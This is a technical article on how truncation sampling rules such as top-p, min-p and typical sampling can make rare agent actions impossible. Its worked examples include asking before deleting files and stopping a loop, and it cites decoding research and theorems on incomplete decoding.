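# How truncation sampling can remove rare but correct or safe actions in language model agents

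## How truncation rules decide which actions an agent can take

Truncation sampling is a way of generating text from a language model that excludes less probable continuations before each draw. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 tokens or more. A truncation rule sets some of these probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The best-known rules date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers designed them to keep story generators from drifting into nonsense. Programs that run language models now offer several of these rules as ordinary settings.

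A language model agent is a program in which the model's output has effects outside the text. The model can write a call to a tool, such as a command that edits a file or sends a message. It can also ask the user a question, decline the task or end the run. Each of these is an action, and the agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action in each situation. Because the agent writes its actions in tokens, a truncation rule designed to improve prose also changes the policy. The rule can make a rare action impossible by reducing its probability from low to zero. This can prevent harmful mistakes, but it can also remove useful actions, such as a request for confirmation that would have prevented a loss.

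### From logits to an action

The model first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(x) for the logit of token x and T for the temperature, a number that the user sets, the formula is

P(x) = exp(z(x)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At a temperature of one this is the model's own distribution. A lower temperature sharpens it and a higher one flattens it. If two logits differ by 2.4, for instance, the first token is about 11 times as probable as the second at temperature one, and about 55 times as probable at temperature 0.6. Drawing at temperature one with nothing removed is exact sampling. Always taking the most probable token is greedy decoding.

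All truncation rules fit one template, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, set out. The rule picks an allowed set A, and the sampler then draws from

P′(x) = P(x)/Z if x is in A, and P′(x) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. What is left over, 1 − Z, is the discarded mass. Dividing by Z leaves the odds between surviving tokens as they were. Each survivor gains in proportion to what it already had, so most of the discarded mass goes to the favourite.

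A low temperature makes a rare action even less likely, but the action keeps a non-zero probability at any temperature above zero. If truncation removes the action, its probability becomes zero, and resampling the same decision will never produce it. This matters most for an agent that faces similar decisions many times.

After each draw, the sampler appends the token to the text and the calculation starts again for the next token. When the tokens complete a tool call, the surrounding program runs it. An action therefore usually takes several draws. The draws that determine the action occur at decision points, which are token positions where different continuations lead to different actions. Stopping can take a single draw because models have a special token that marks the end of their output.

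### Top-k and nucleus sampling

In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin generated stories with top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step. They used k = 10. They restricted sampling because unrestricted sampling sometimes produces a very unlikely word, and the rest of the story suffers because the model was not trained on such errors.

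The familiar alternative is to search for the most probable text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that this made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat itself endlessly. Exact sampling from the same model gave incoherent text, which they blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but receive too much probability in total.

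A fixed k handles this tail badly, because the number of sensible next words changes from one position to the next. Where hundreds of words would do, a small k makes the text bland. Where only one or two would do, a large k lets in unsuitable words, and the rescaling then makes those words more probable than the model had made them. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in which the allowed set is the smallest set of tokens that satisfies

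Σ P(x) ≥ p, summed over x in A.

Top-p sampling adds tokens to a set in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stops as soon as their total probability reaches p. In the paper's setting, the set usually held between one and a thousand tokens. The total probability of the discarded tokens can never exceed 1 − p, whereas top-k does not guarantee this limit.

Top-p sampling limits the total probability of the words it removes to 1 − p. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that it can still remove a word with a probability of almost 1 − p because more probable words already add up to p. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling kept only "Trump", so the model could not choose any other next word. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a word with a probability of 0.04 is usually a strong candidate rather than part of a noisy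 tail.

### Rules that set a minimum probability

Hewitt and colleagues drew the conclusion that a rule should ask how probable each token is, and not how much probability the tokens above it have used up. Their epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed floor:

A = {x : P(x) > ε}.

Threshold rules remove tokens whose probability falls below a floor. One set of experiments tried floors between 0.0001 and 0.001. The rationale is that a trained model mixes the true distribution of language with a small, nearly uniform probability on every token, which limits the training penalty for unexpected words. A token with a probability well above that uniform level must therefore get it from the true distribution. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later justified threshold rules with a proof in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

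A fixed floor has a weakness of its own. After the word "The", thousands of continuations are reasonable and each is improbable, so epsilon sampling cuts far too many. Eta sampling lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out. It uses the entropy h = −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is the average surprise of the next token and grows as the probabilities even out. The rule is

A = {x : P(x) > η}, with η = min(ε, α · exp(−h)),

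and the authors set α to the square root of ε. The quantity exp(−h) is the probability that each token would have if the same entropy came from equally likely options. With ε = 0.0009, α is 0.03, so the entropy term takes over once the distribution is about as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens. Below that, eta and epsilon sampling are the same rule.

One of the small tests in that paper is relevant to agents. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that listed countries with their capitals. Top-p allowed only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. The same strictness that made top-p exclude all but one surname after "Donald" blocked wrong answers here. Hewitt and colleagues remarked that top-p might therefore suit question answering better.

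Min-p sampling makes the floor relative to the favourite. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, defined it as

A = {x : P(x) ≥ b · max P},

where max P is the probability of the most probable token and b is the setting, for which they suggest 0.05 to 0.1. A confident model gets a high floor and an unsure one a low floor. Their aim was to let writers raise the temperature for variety without getting gibberish. In one of their examples a sentence about rainbows breaks off before the word "light", to which the model gives 98.3 percent. At temperature three that share falls to 34.4 percent. Top-p then still admits "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

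Min-p still reacts to temperature, however, since temperature changes the ratio between a token and the favourite. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-nσ*, asked the model LLaMA-3-8B to pick a random digit. With min-p at 0.1 and temperature one, only digits survived. At temperature 1.5 the allowed set also took in "123" and a blank-space character. Their own rule works on the logits:

A = {x : z(x) > max z − n · σ},

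where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary and n is normally 1. They had observed that most logits form a bell-shaped background, with a few informative tokens standing far above it. Dividing every logit by T divides the maximum and σ by T as well, so the allowed set stays the same at every temperature.

At temperature one, top-nσ amounts to min-p with a threshold b that depends on the spread of the logits. It keeps tokens whose logits are within nσ of the maximum, which means their probabilities are at least exp(−nσ) times the highest probability. For a typical spread of σ = 2.2, Tang and colleagues calculate that min-p with b = 0.1 corresponds to top-nσ with n of about 1.05.

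New variants keep appearing. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the minimum probability to the sum of the squared probabilities, so the user has no parameter to choose. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the sorted logits at their steepest drop, giving more weight to drops near the top of the list.

### Locally typical sampling can remove the favourite

Every rule so far keeps an unbroken stretch from the top of the ranking. Locally typical sampling does not. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, started from research on human speech, which suggests that speakers avoid words that carry either very much or very little information. The information in a word is −log P(x), so a near-certain word carries almost none. The entropy h is the amount to expect at that position. Their procedure ranks tokens by the distance

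|h + log P(x)|,

smallest first, and takes tokens from that list until their total probability reaches a mass setting τ. A token can therefore drop out for being too predictable, as Hewitt and colleagues noted.

In a constructed example, one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each, so the entropy is about 5.20 nats. The most probable token has an information content of 1.20 nats, which is 3.99 from the entropy. Each of the others has 6.91 nats, which is 1.71 from the entropy. The sampler ranks tokens by this distance, smallest first, so all 700 come before the most probable token. With τ = 0.2, it stops after about 200 of them and excludes the most probable token, which is 300 times as probable as any it keeps. That token is included only when τ exceeds 0.7, the combined probability of the other 700.

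(The paper also writes the rule as an optimisation, choosing the set with the smallest sum of distances whose mass reaches τ. Read literally, that formula would select the favourite alone in this case, because one distance of 3.99 is less than 200 distances of 1.71. The example follows the sorting procedure, which the authors describe as the way to implement the rule.)

The setting of 0.2 is realistic. Meister and colleagues tested it on stories from GPT-2, where it received an average human rating of 4.15, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods. The standard error was 0.02, so these are close to ties, and stories can apparently lose their most predictable words without being rated worse. An agent, however, could lose its ability to stop if the 0.3 token began a stop signal and the other 700 tokens were different ways of continuing. This effect requires a flat distribution. When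 the model strongly favours one or a few tokens, as it often will when choosing between a handful of actions, typical and nucleus sampling usually keep the same set.

### A request to delete some files

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete some files. Treat each possible action as a single token, and let the model give these probabilities:

- 0.88 to deleting the files
- 0.08 to listing them first
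- 0.025 to asking the user for confirmation
- 0.01 to refusing
- 0.005 to deleting a wider folder that contains them

The table applies the real truncation rules to invented numbers. The temperature is 1 unless the table gives another value. The last column shows the discarded probability mass, measured using the model's original probabilities.

| Rule and setting | How the cut falls | Actions left | Discarded mass |
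|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | only five candidates | all five | 0 |
| Epsilon or eta, ε = 0.0009 | floor 0.0009 | all five | 0 |
| Min-p 0.02 | floor 0.0176 | delete, list, ask | 0.015 |
| Min-p 0.05 | floor 0.044 | delete, list | 0.04 |
| Top-p 0.95 | total reaches 0.96 | delete, list | 0.04 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | total reaches 0.96 | delete, list | 0.04 |
| Min-p 0.1 | floor 0.088 | delete | 0.12 |
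| Top-nσ, n = 1, if σ = 2.2 | floor about 0.098 | delete | 0.12 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | first token reaches 0.979 | delete | 0.12 |

Under exact sampling, the agent asks or refuses in 3.5 percent of draws. Under top-p 0.95, it never does either, and immediate deletion rises from 88 to about 91.7 percent of draws. Top-p 0.95 also removes the wider deletion, which exact sampling would produce in 0.5 percent of draws. Top-k with k = 20 keeps the question, the refusal and the wider deletion.

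The table includes both ends of the min-p range that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05 the agent may still look at the files before it deletes them, and at 0.1 it may not, whereas in fiction the choice between these settings is a matter of taste.

Treating each action as one token may understate how easily truncation removes cautious actions. An agent can begin a question in many ways. Suppose the 0.025 probability of asking is split among "Before" (0.010), "Should" (0.008) and "Just" (0.007). Min-p at 0.02 kept the question when it was one token, but its floor of 0.0176 now removes all three openings. A tool call in a fixed format avoids this problem because nearly all of its probability is on one opening token. Truncation is therefore more likely to remove an action whose probability is spread over many wordings than an equally probable action with only one.

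An action remains possible only if, for at least one of its wordings, the allowed set includes the next token at every step. When an agent writes out a plan before acting, the choice of a word in the plan may already determine the tool call.

### Temperature before or after the cut

The result in the last row of the table depends on whether the sampler applies temperature or top-p first. If it applies temperature first, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of deleting from 0.88 to 0.979. That exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p removes listing. If the sampler applies top-p first, both deleting and listing survive, and temperature then reduces the probability of listing to 0.018.

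Widely used programs apply temperature and truncation in different orders. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, before drawing a token. llama.cpp, which people often use to run models on their own machines, applies temperature last. Excluding steps that are off by default, its server applies top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95, min-p at 0.05 and then temperature at 0.8, according to Debian's manual page *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*.

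With the same four values, the file-deletion example gives different results in the two sequences. In the llama.cpp order, top-p keeps deleting and listing, min-p removes nothing more, and temperature leaves listing with a probability of just under 5 percent. In the vLLM order, temperature comes first and moves deletion to 0.937 and listing to 0.0468. The min-p floor is then 0.05 × 0.937, or 0.0469. Listing falls just below it, so only deletion remains. Two agents with identical settings could therefore differ in whether they can list files before deleting them, depending on which program runs them.

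Applying min-p with setting b after temperature T keeps the same tokens as applying it with setting b^T before temperature. At T = 0.6, a setting of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to 0.166 on the model's original probabilities. At T = 1.5 it is equivalent to 0.011, which in the example allows asking and refusing again but still excludes the wider deletion. A user who lowers the temperature to make an agent steadier may therefore remove some actions entirely as well as making others less frequent. Top-k, top-nσ and min-k avoid this because temperature does not change which tokens they allow.

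### What a cutoff leaves out of account

The formulas above use only probabilities or logits and a number the user chooses, so they don't account for whether an action is correct or safe. If two labels in the example were exchanged, so that the model gave 0.025 to deleting the wider folder and 0.005 to asking, top-p 0.95 would cut at the same place and discard the same mass. That mass would now be mostly the worst outcome on the list, deleting the wider folder, instead of mostly asking, the cautious action.

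The choice of setting cannot repair this in general. With the original numbers, min-p at 0.01 has a floor of 0.0088, which keeps the refusal at 0.01 and drops the wider deletion at 0.005. That works because the refusal happens to rank higher. Once the labels have changed places, no rule that keeps an unbroken stretch from the top can allow the question and exclude the wider deletion. (Typical sampling ranks these five actions in the same order, so it offers no way out.)

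A fair defense of truncation is that its designers treated low probability as a sign of bad text, not a definition of it, and that for stories the sign is reliable enough to be useful. Holtzman and colleagues described choosing the cutoff as locating a model's "trustworthy prediction zone". By the same reasoning, a well-trained agent's improbable actions should mostly be mistakes, and the user is better off without them.

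How far the reply applies to actions depends on why an action is improbable. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, argue that probability is an unreliable measure of quality even for ordinary text, partly because word frequencies are averages over many topics. To compare truncation rules, they therefore arranged the sentences of English Wikipedia in a tree and checked, for 593 sentence openings, how well the words each rule allowed matched the words that came next anywhere in the data. They counted any word that occurred as reasonable, however rare it was.

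The point about averages seems to apply more strongly to an agent. Its 0.025 probability of asking may reflect many similar-looking requests, in most of which the user did want the files deleted. In the few where the folder held the only copy of something, asking was the right action, but the model may have been unable to distinguish those cases from the rest. A low probability of this kind doesn't indicate noise. The probability of deleting the wider folder may be noise, or it may come from training examples in which the user meant that, but the cutoff depends only on the size of a probability and not on its source.

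Wikipedia can serve as a rough standard for which words are reasonable, but actions would have to be judged by their results, which differ from folder to folder. Hewitt and colleagues thought the effects of truncation on whole sequences were very difficult to work out even for plain text, and they listed the question "what kinds of sequences are we disallowing?" among the limitations of their work. Answering it for an agent would require comparing how many of the discarded actions would have helped the user with how many would have done harm.

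## The arithmetic of losing a rare action over many steps

In the file-deletion example, the agent asked the user for confirmation in 2.5 percent of draws. Agents often repeat similar choices, so this small chance can add up. An agent that tidies a company's archive may face nearly the same choice at every folder, which gives it a large chance of asking at least once over the whole job.

### Fifty folders

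If an action has probability p at each of n independent choices, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With the example's probabilities and 50 folders, an agent using exact sampling asks the user at least once with probability 1 − 0.975^50, or 72 percent. It deletes the wider folder at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 percent. Top-p sampling at 0.95 discards both the safe question and the harmful deletion at every folder, so both probabilities become zero.

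Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the job a single question can protect. If the user's answer covers the whole job ("keep anything without a backup"), one early question may protect every later folder. But if one of the 50 folders holds the only copy of something and the agent can't tell which, a question helps only if the agent asks it at that folder, while deleting a wider folder does harm wherever it happens. Top-p 0.95 then gives up a 2.5 percent chance of a useful question and avoids a 22 percent chance of an accident. The chance that an action happens at least once is a natural measure for a harm that needs only one occurrence, but it can greatly overstate the value of a safeguard.

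The formula also assumes that the agent hesitates equally at every folder. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form,

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behavior. They studied harmful outputs and found that many queries had a chance below 0.01, while much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest chances. Such concentration changes the effect of a cutoff. Suppose the agent asks with probability 0.25 at five suspicious-looking folders and never asks at the other 45. The average is still 0.025, and exact sampling asks at least once in 76 percent of jobs. If deletion takes the remaining 0.75 at those five folders, top-p 0.95 keeps the question there and costs nothing.

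Real requests probably vary this much. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that changing one verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss", reliably flipped a model's decision to call a tool, and it uses such pairs to locate the decision inside the model. Truncation does the most damage to an agent that gives cautious actions a small probability at every step, and the least to one that gives them a high probability at the steps where they are needed.

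Language models sometimes repeat a line or a tool call until they run out of tokens. Each repetition tends to make the next more likely, so leaving the loop, already a rare action, becomes rarer. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate the chance that a loop survives by multiplying the probabilities of continuing at each step. If each repetition offers one exit with probability 0.08, a model using exact sampling leaves the loop within 50 repetitions 98 percent of the time. With top-p 0.9, the model never leaves, because the continuation has a probability of 0.92 and is therefore the only option kept. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied before top-p, a continuation probability of about 0.82 is enough to remove the exit.

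Chen and Wang tested how often this happens by repeating sentences and structured lines up to 200 times in the context of eleven open models. Under top-p 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of these passages had no exit left during the last ten repetitions, while under exact sampling all of them still had one. Because the researchers imposed the repetition, these figures describe long-running loops and don't measure how often loops start. Even under exact sampling, a model may run out of tokens before it samples a very unlikely exit.

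### A hundred attempts at a rare solution

Developers often run an agent on the same task many times and keep an attempt that passes a test. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as before with k in place of n.

Suppose the model must choose between two branches early in a task. The wrong one has probability 0.97 and the right one 0.03, and every attempt that takes the right branch succeeds. In 100 attempts without truncation, the agent finds the solution at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. Top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 both remove the right branch, so an agent using either one never finds the solution.

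A low temperature without truncation has a milder effect than a cutoff, because more attempts can make up for a low temperature but not a cutoff. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of the right branch falls to about 0.003. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then 26 percent, and with a thousand attempts it returns to 95 percent.

Benchmarks report pass@k as an average over tasks, which hides how the rare successes are distributed among them. If every task has a 3 percent chance of success per attempt, pass@100 is about 95 percent. If half the tasks have a 6 percent chance and the other half have no chance, the average for one attempt is still 3 percent, but pass@100 is about 50 percent. A developer therefore can't determine from the single-attempt success rate how much truncation could lose.

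When an agent must be dependable, the chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, matters more than the chance that at least one does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent solved 53 percent of tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 16 percent in all five. If the branch with probability 0.03 is a mistake and the other branch is right, exact sampling avoids the mistake in ten straight attempts only 74 percent of the time. Truncation avoids it every time, but the same cutoff would make the task impossible if the rare branch were the right one.

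### Errors from the tail accumulate too

The 95 percent figure holds only if nothing goes wrong after the agent takes the right branch. Exact sampling also keeps the tail at every other position, and an agent's run may have thousands. Suppose each token has a 0.0005 chance of being a tail token that ruins the attempt, and an attempt takes 4,000 tokens. The chance of a clean attempt is 0.9995^4000, or 13.5 percent. The chance that an attempt takes the right branch and stays clean is then 0.03 × 0.135, or about 0.004, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only 33 percent.

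The table compares this with a task whose correct branch has probability 0.3, high enough that top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 both keep it. The table assumes that truncation removes every token that would ruin the task, which favors truncation.

| Probability of the right branch | Attempts | Exact, no tail errors | Exact, with tail errors | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 3% | 0.4% | 0 |
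| 0.03 | 100 | 95% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When truncation removes the right branch for being too rare, exact sampling succeeds more often, but only by 0.4 percentage points on a single attempt. When truncation keeps the branch, a single attempt is about seven times as likely to succeed as it is with exact sampling. An agent working on a user's real files usually gets one attempt, while a developer searching for a solution in a test environment may get hundreds.

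These results depend heavily on the error rate. At 0.00005 per token, the 33 percent becomes 92 percent. At the original rate, a run of 40,000 tokens has about a two in a billion chance of being clean, so keeping the rare branch has almost no benefit.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, offers indirect evidence about the error rate. He tested open models on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Six of the models he ran with and without truncation stayed fairly accurate as the temperature rose. For these six, no truncation rule reliably beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 percentage points. The multiple-choice answers had a median length of about 400 tokens. An error rate of 0.0005 per token would ruin 18 percent of answers that long, so a model that would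 otherwise get half the questions right would lose 9 points. The rate in the example is therefore probably too high for these models, although the upper confidence limit for the largest gain was also 9 points.

Other models behaved very differently at a temperature of 1.3. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of multiple-choice answers that ran to the token limit rose by 75 percentage points between 0.7 and 1.3, and all the ones La Rosa checked at 1.3 were gibberish. If three quarters of answers turn into gibberish within about 400 tokens, the error rate is roughly 0.0035 per token, seven times the rate in the example. Truncation recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The case for a cutoff is strong for a model like this at 1.3, but that temperature is above the usual defaults, which La Rosa puts between 0.6 and 1.0.

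An agent can also recover from many errors. If it runs a faulty command, it usually sees an error message and can try again. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) built a filter that blocked a coding agent's actions when they seemed likely to fail and made the agent plan again. On a benchmark of real software problems, failed executions fell from 21 to 15 percent of calls, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 49 to 44 percent. They explain that the new plan didn't always work and that the filter also blocked some actions that would have succeeded. The filter blocked whole actions instead of cutting off improbable tokens, but either method can remove good actions along with errors, and removing errors helps little if the agent could easily have corrected them.

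### One action with many wordings

The calculations so far gave each action a single probability, but truncation rules act on tokens. The probability of an action is

P(action) = Σ ∏ P(token | earlier tokens),

where the product runs over the tokens of one wording and the sum runs over all wordings that lead to the action. The three ways of opening a question in the file-deletion example showed that splitting this total across wordings can remove an action.

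Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described a related problem with multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of the probability for that idea to "bathtub", which isn't listed. A program that picks the most probable option may then choose "puddle". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for each option by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the probability of all its synonyms, then adds up the losses. The competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of the unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options.

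Holtzman, West and colleagues noted that this problem mostly doesn't affect free generation. If most of the probability belongs to valid answers, the model will probably write one, whichever wording it uses. That holds for exact sampling, but truncation makes the competition between wordings matter again.

Suppose an agent deletes files immediately with probability 0.88 and does something safe with probability 0.12. In one version, all the safe responses start with the same token. In another, they start with twelve different tokens, each with probability 0.01. The table shows how often the agent takes a safe action.

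| Rule | One opening at 0.12 | Twelve openings at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 12% | 12% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 12% | 12% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 12% | 7.4% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 12% | 2.2% |
| Min-p 0.05 | 12% | 0 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1, if σ = 2.2 | 12% | 0 |

Min-p 0.05 removes tokens with a probability below 0.044 here, so it removes the safe responses' openings if there are twelve but keeps the opening if there is only one. Top-p keeps seven of the twelve at 0.95 and two at 0.9. Over 50 such choices, an agent using exact sampling would act safely at least once 99.8 percent of the time. With min-p 0.05, it would never act safely if the safe responses had twelve openings.

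A shared first token can also save a rare action. Suppose asking the user has a probability of only 0.02. If its first token is not shared, it falls below the same floor of 0.044 and is removed. But if asking and listing the files, which has a probability of 0.08, both start with "Before", that token has a probability of 0.10 and stays above the floor. When the two continuations separate a few words later, asking has a probability of 0.2 and listing 0.8. Min-p 0.05 keeps both, so the agent still asks about 2 percent of the time.

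An action can survive truncation at several forks like this and still be very rare overall. If it needs a continuation with probability 0.3 at each of four two-way forks, its total probability is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent, yet top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 both keep it. Min-p 0.05 removes the safe response with twelve openings, even though that response is about 15 times as likely. Predicting which actions a cutoff removes therefore requires the probabilities at each token, not just the total for each action.

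### Choices made before the action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the choice may be nearly settled by the time the tool call starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.90 for two models on two benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the classifier's predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. Shifting the activations toward the opposite choice changed the action in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, so the early signal partly caused the action.

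For most of these runs, a cutoff at the start of the tool call probably changes little, because the alternative is already very unlikely. In the others, a word in the reasoning may determine which action the agent takes. Entropy measurements are consistent with this. Grotov and Malykh scored agents' text with a small second model and found high entropy in the reasoning and much lower entropy in the tool calls. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that entropy tends to jump at the start of an action and then decline. Both findings can hold if the opening of an action still contains a choice and the rest mostly follows a fixed format.

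A model can reconsider at many points while reasoning, though the probability at each point may be tiny. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "reasoning sparks" for improbable words such as "wait" and "perhaps" that can start a new line of thought. Suppose that at each of 400 tokens in a plan, the model has a 0.001 chance of writing "Wait" and then noticing a danger. Under exact sampling, this happens in 33 percent of plans. Min-p 0.05 removes the word wherever the most probable token has a probability above 0.02, which is almost everywhere, so the model could lose nearly all of these chances to notice the danger.

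Irrelevant words accumulate in the same way. Huang and colleagues found out-of-place words like "cost" and "fine" in mathematical reasoning. Among low-probability tokens, useful words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones, so the researchers used a floor of 0.02 times the highest token probability to separate them. This supports a lower floor than Nguyen and colleagues suggest for min-p. But the two groups can still overlap, and a warning word in an agent's plan may be rarer than "wait" in a mathematical solution.

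In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the positions where reasoning changes direction. They measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for competition mathematics. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent had more than 0.672. The high-entropy tokens, which they called forking tokens, included many words like "however" and "suppose". Lowering the temperature only at these tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others, while raising it only at the others could produce nonsense. This suggests that a sampler should keep more candidate tokens at forks and fewer elsewhere, as top-p and min-p already do to some extent.

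However, the losses described above mostly happen at positions that this definition leaves out. An entropy of 0.672 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, and ordinary cutoffs keep both. The file-deletion choice has an entropy of 0.48, and the choice between branches at 0.97 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.13, so neither counts as a forking token, even though each can decide the outcome. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), a study of an agent that works with several kinds of media, found that 79.2 percent of the steps identified as critical had above-average entropy. It links most of the other 20.8 percent to short or easy tasks.

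A more direct method is to change a token and see if the result differs. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) takes a model's answer, substitutes other possible tokens at each position and samples new endings. With GPT-3.5, changing a single token could change the final answer. *Forking Fast* (2026) needs fewer samples, because the likely outcomes change little over long stretches of text and then shift at a few points. A researcher could test a truncation rule the same way, by inserting the tokens it discards and counting how often the agent then does something better or worse.

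Early words matter in long agent runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. This happened even at temperature zero, where small numerical differences in the software can change the output. Because runs can diverge this way, the zero probabilities in this section hold only for a fixed context. A cutoff may make asking impossible after one plan, while asking may still be likely after a slightly different plan.

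### How often a cutoff leaves one option

In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) measured how often a cutoff leaves only one token available. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. At 60 percent of positions, the most probable token alone exceeded 0.95, so the sampler could only select that token. These positions accounted for only 12 percent of the researchers' measure of how much the cutoff sharpened the model's distribution. The model was probably so certain at most of these positions that the cutoff removed very little.

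In their experiments with a smaller model of 2 billion parameters, the allowed set held 99 percent of the probability on average. At that rate, over 4,000 tokens, exact sampling would draw about 40 that the cutoff forbids. Most of those draws must be harmless, or long answers from exact sampling would almost never be right. La Rosa's more robust models did about as well without truncation as with it. Either few of the forbidden tokens matter for ordinary questions, or the effects of the helpful and harmful ones roughly cancel out.

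None of these measurements gives the probability that an agent will ask, refuse or find a rare solution at a decision point. The values 0.025, 0.03, 0.0005 and 0.001 are illustrations, and the formulas show what follows from them, not how often they occur in real agents. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines a measure close to what is needed, the exclusion rate, which is the share of tokens in human writing that fall outside a rule's allowed set. For agents, researchers could collect runs in which a question or an unusual step prevented a failure and check whether the cutoff would have allowed every token of that action. They would need to do the same for runs that ended in an accident.

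## What the theorems prove about cutting the tail

Several theorems about truncation hold regardless of the probabilities an agent assigns to its actions. The clearest proof of harm concerns stopping, which an agent can do with a single token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a model certain to finish its text may never finish once truncation removes low-probability tokens. Other theorems support cutting the tail, but they are based on how well a token fits the distribution of real text, a standard that suits prose better than actions.

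### A model that can no longer stop

Welleck and colleagues call a model consistent if it has zero probability of generating text forever. Most practical networks are consistent because their internal values stay within fixed limits. This keeps the probability of the end token above some positive number ξ, so the chance that the model is still generating after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

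A decoding method is incomplete if it always leaves out part of the vocabulary. Greedy decoding and top-k are incomplete, and so is top-p whenever the least probable token has a probability below 1 − p. The theorem states that for any incomplete method, there is a consistent model from which it produces endless text with probability one. The proof uses a small network whose internal state includes a part that is always positive. This part has positive weights in the scores of ordinary tokens and negative weights in the score of the end token, so the end token ranks last at every position, although its probability never approaches zero. Even a rule that drops only the lowest-ranked token would drop the end token every time, and the text would never end.

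Suppose a model has four ordinary tokens and gives its end token a probability of 0.01 at each step. Exact sampling is sure to stop eventually, and it stops within 500 tokens 99.3 percent of the time. Top-k with k = 4 never stops, and neither does top-p with p = 0.95, because the four ordinary tokens together have a probability of 0.99. An action that an agent needs only once in a long run can easily have a similarly low probability at each step, so that low probability is weak evidence that the action is unwanted.

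The theorem proves that such a model exists but doesn't show whether trained models behave this way. To find out, Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of small recurrent network on Wikipedia text and gave them ten-token openings to continue. They counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

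| Method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
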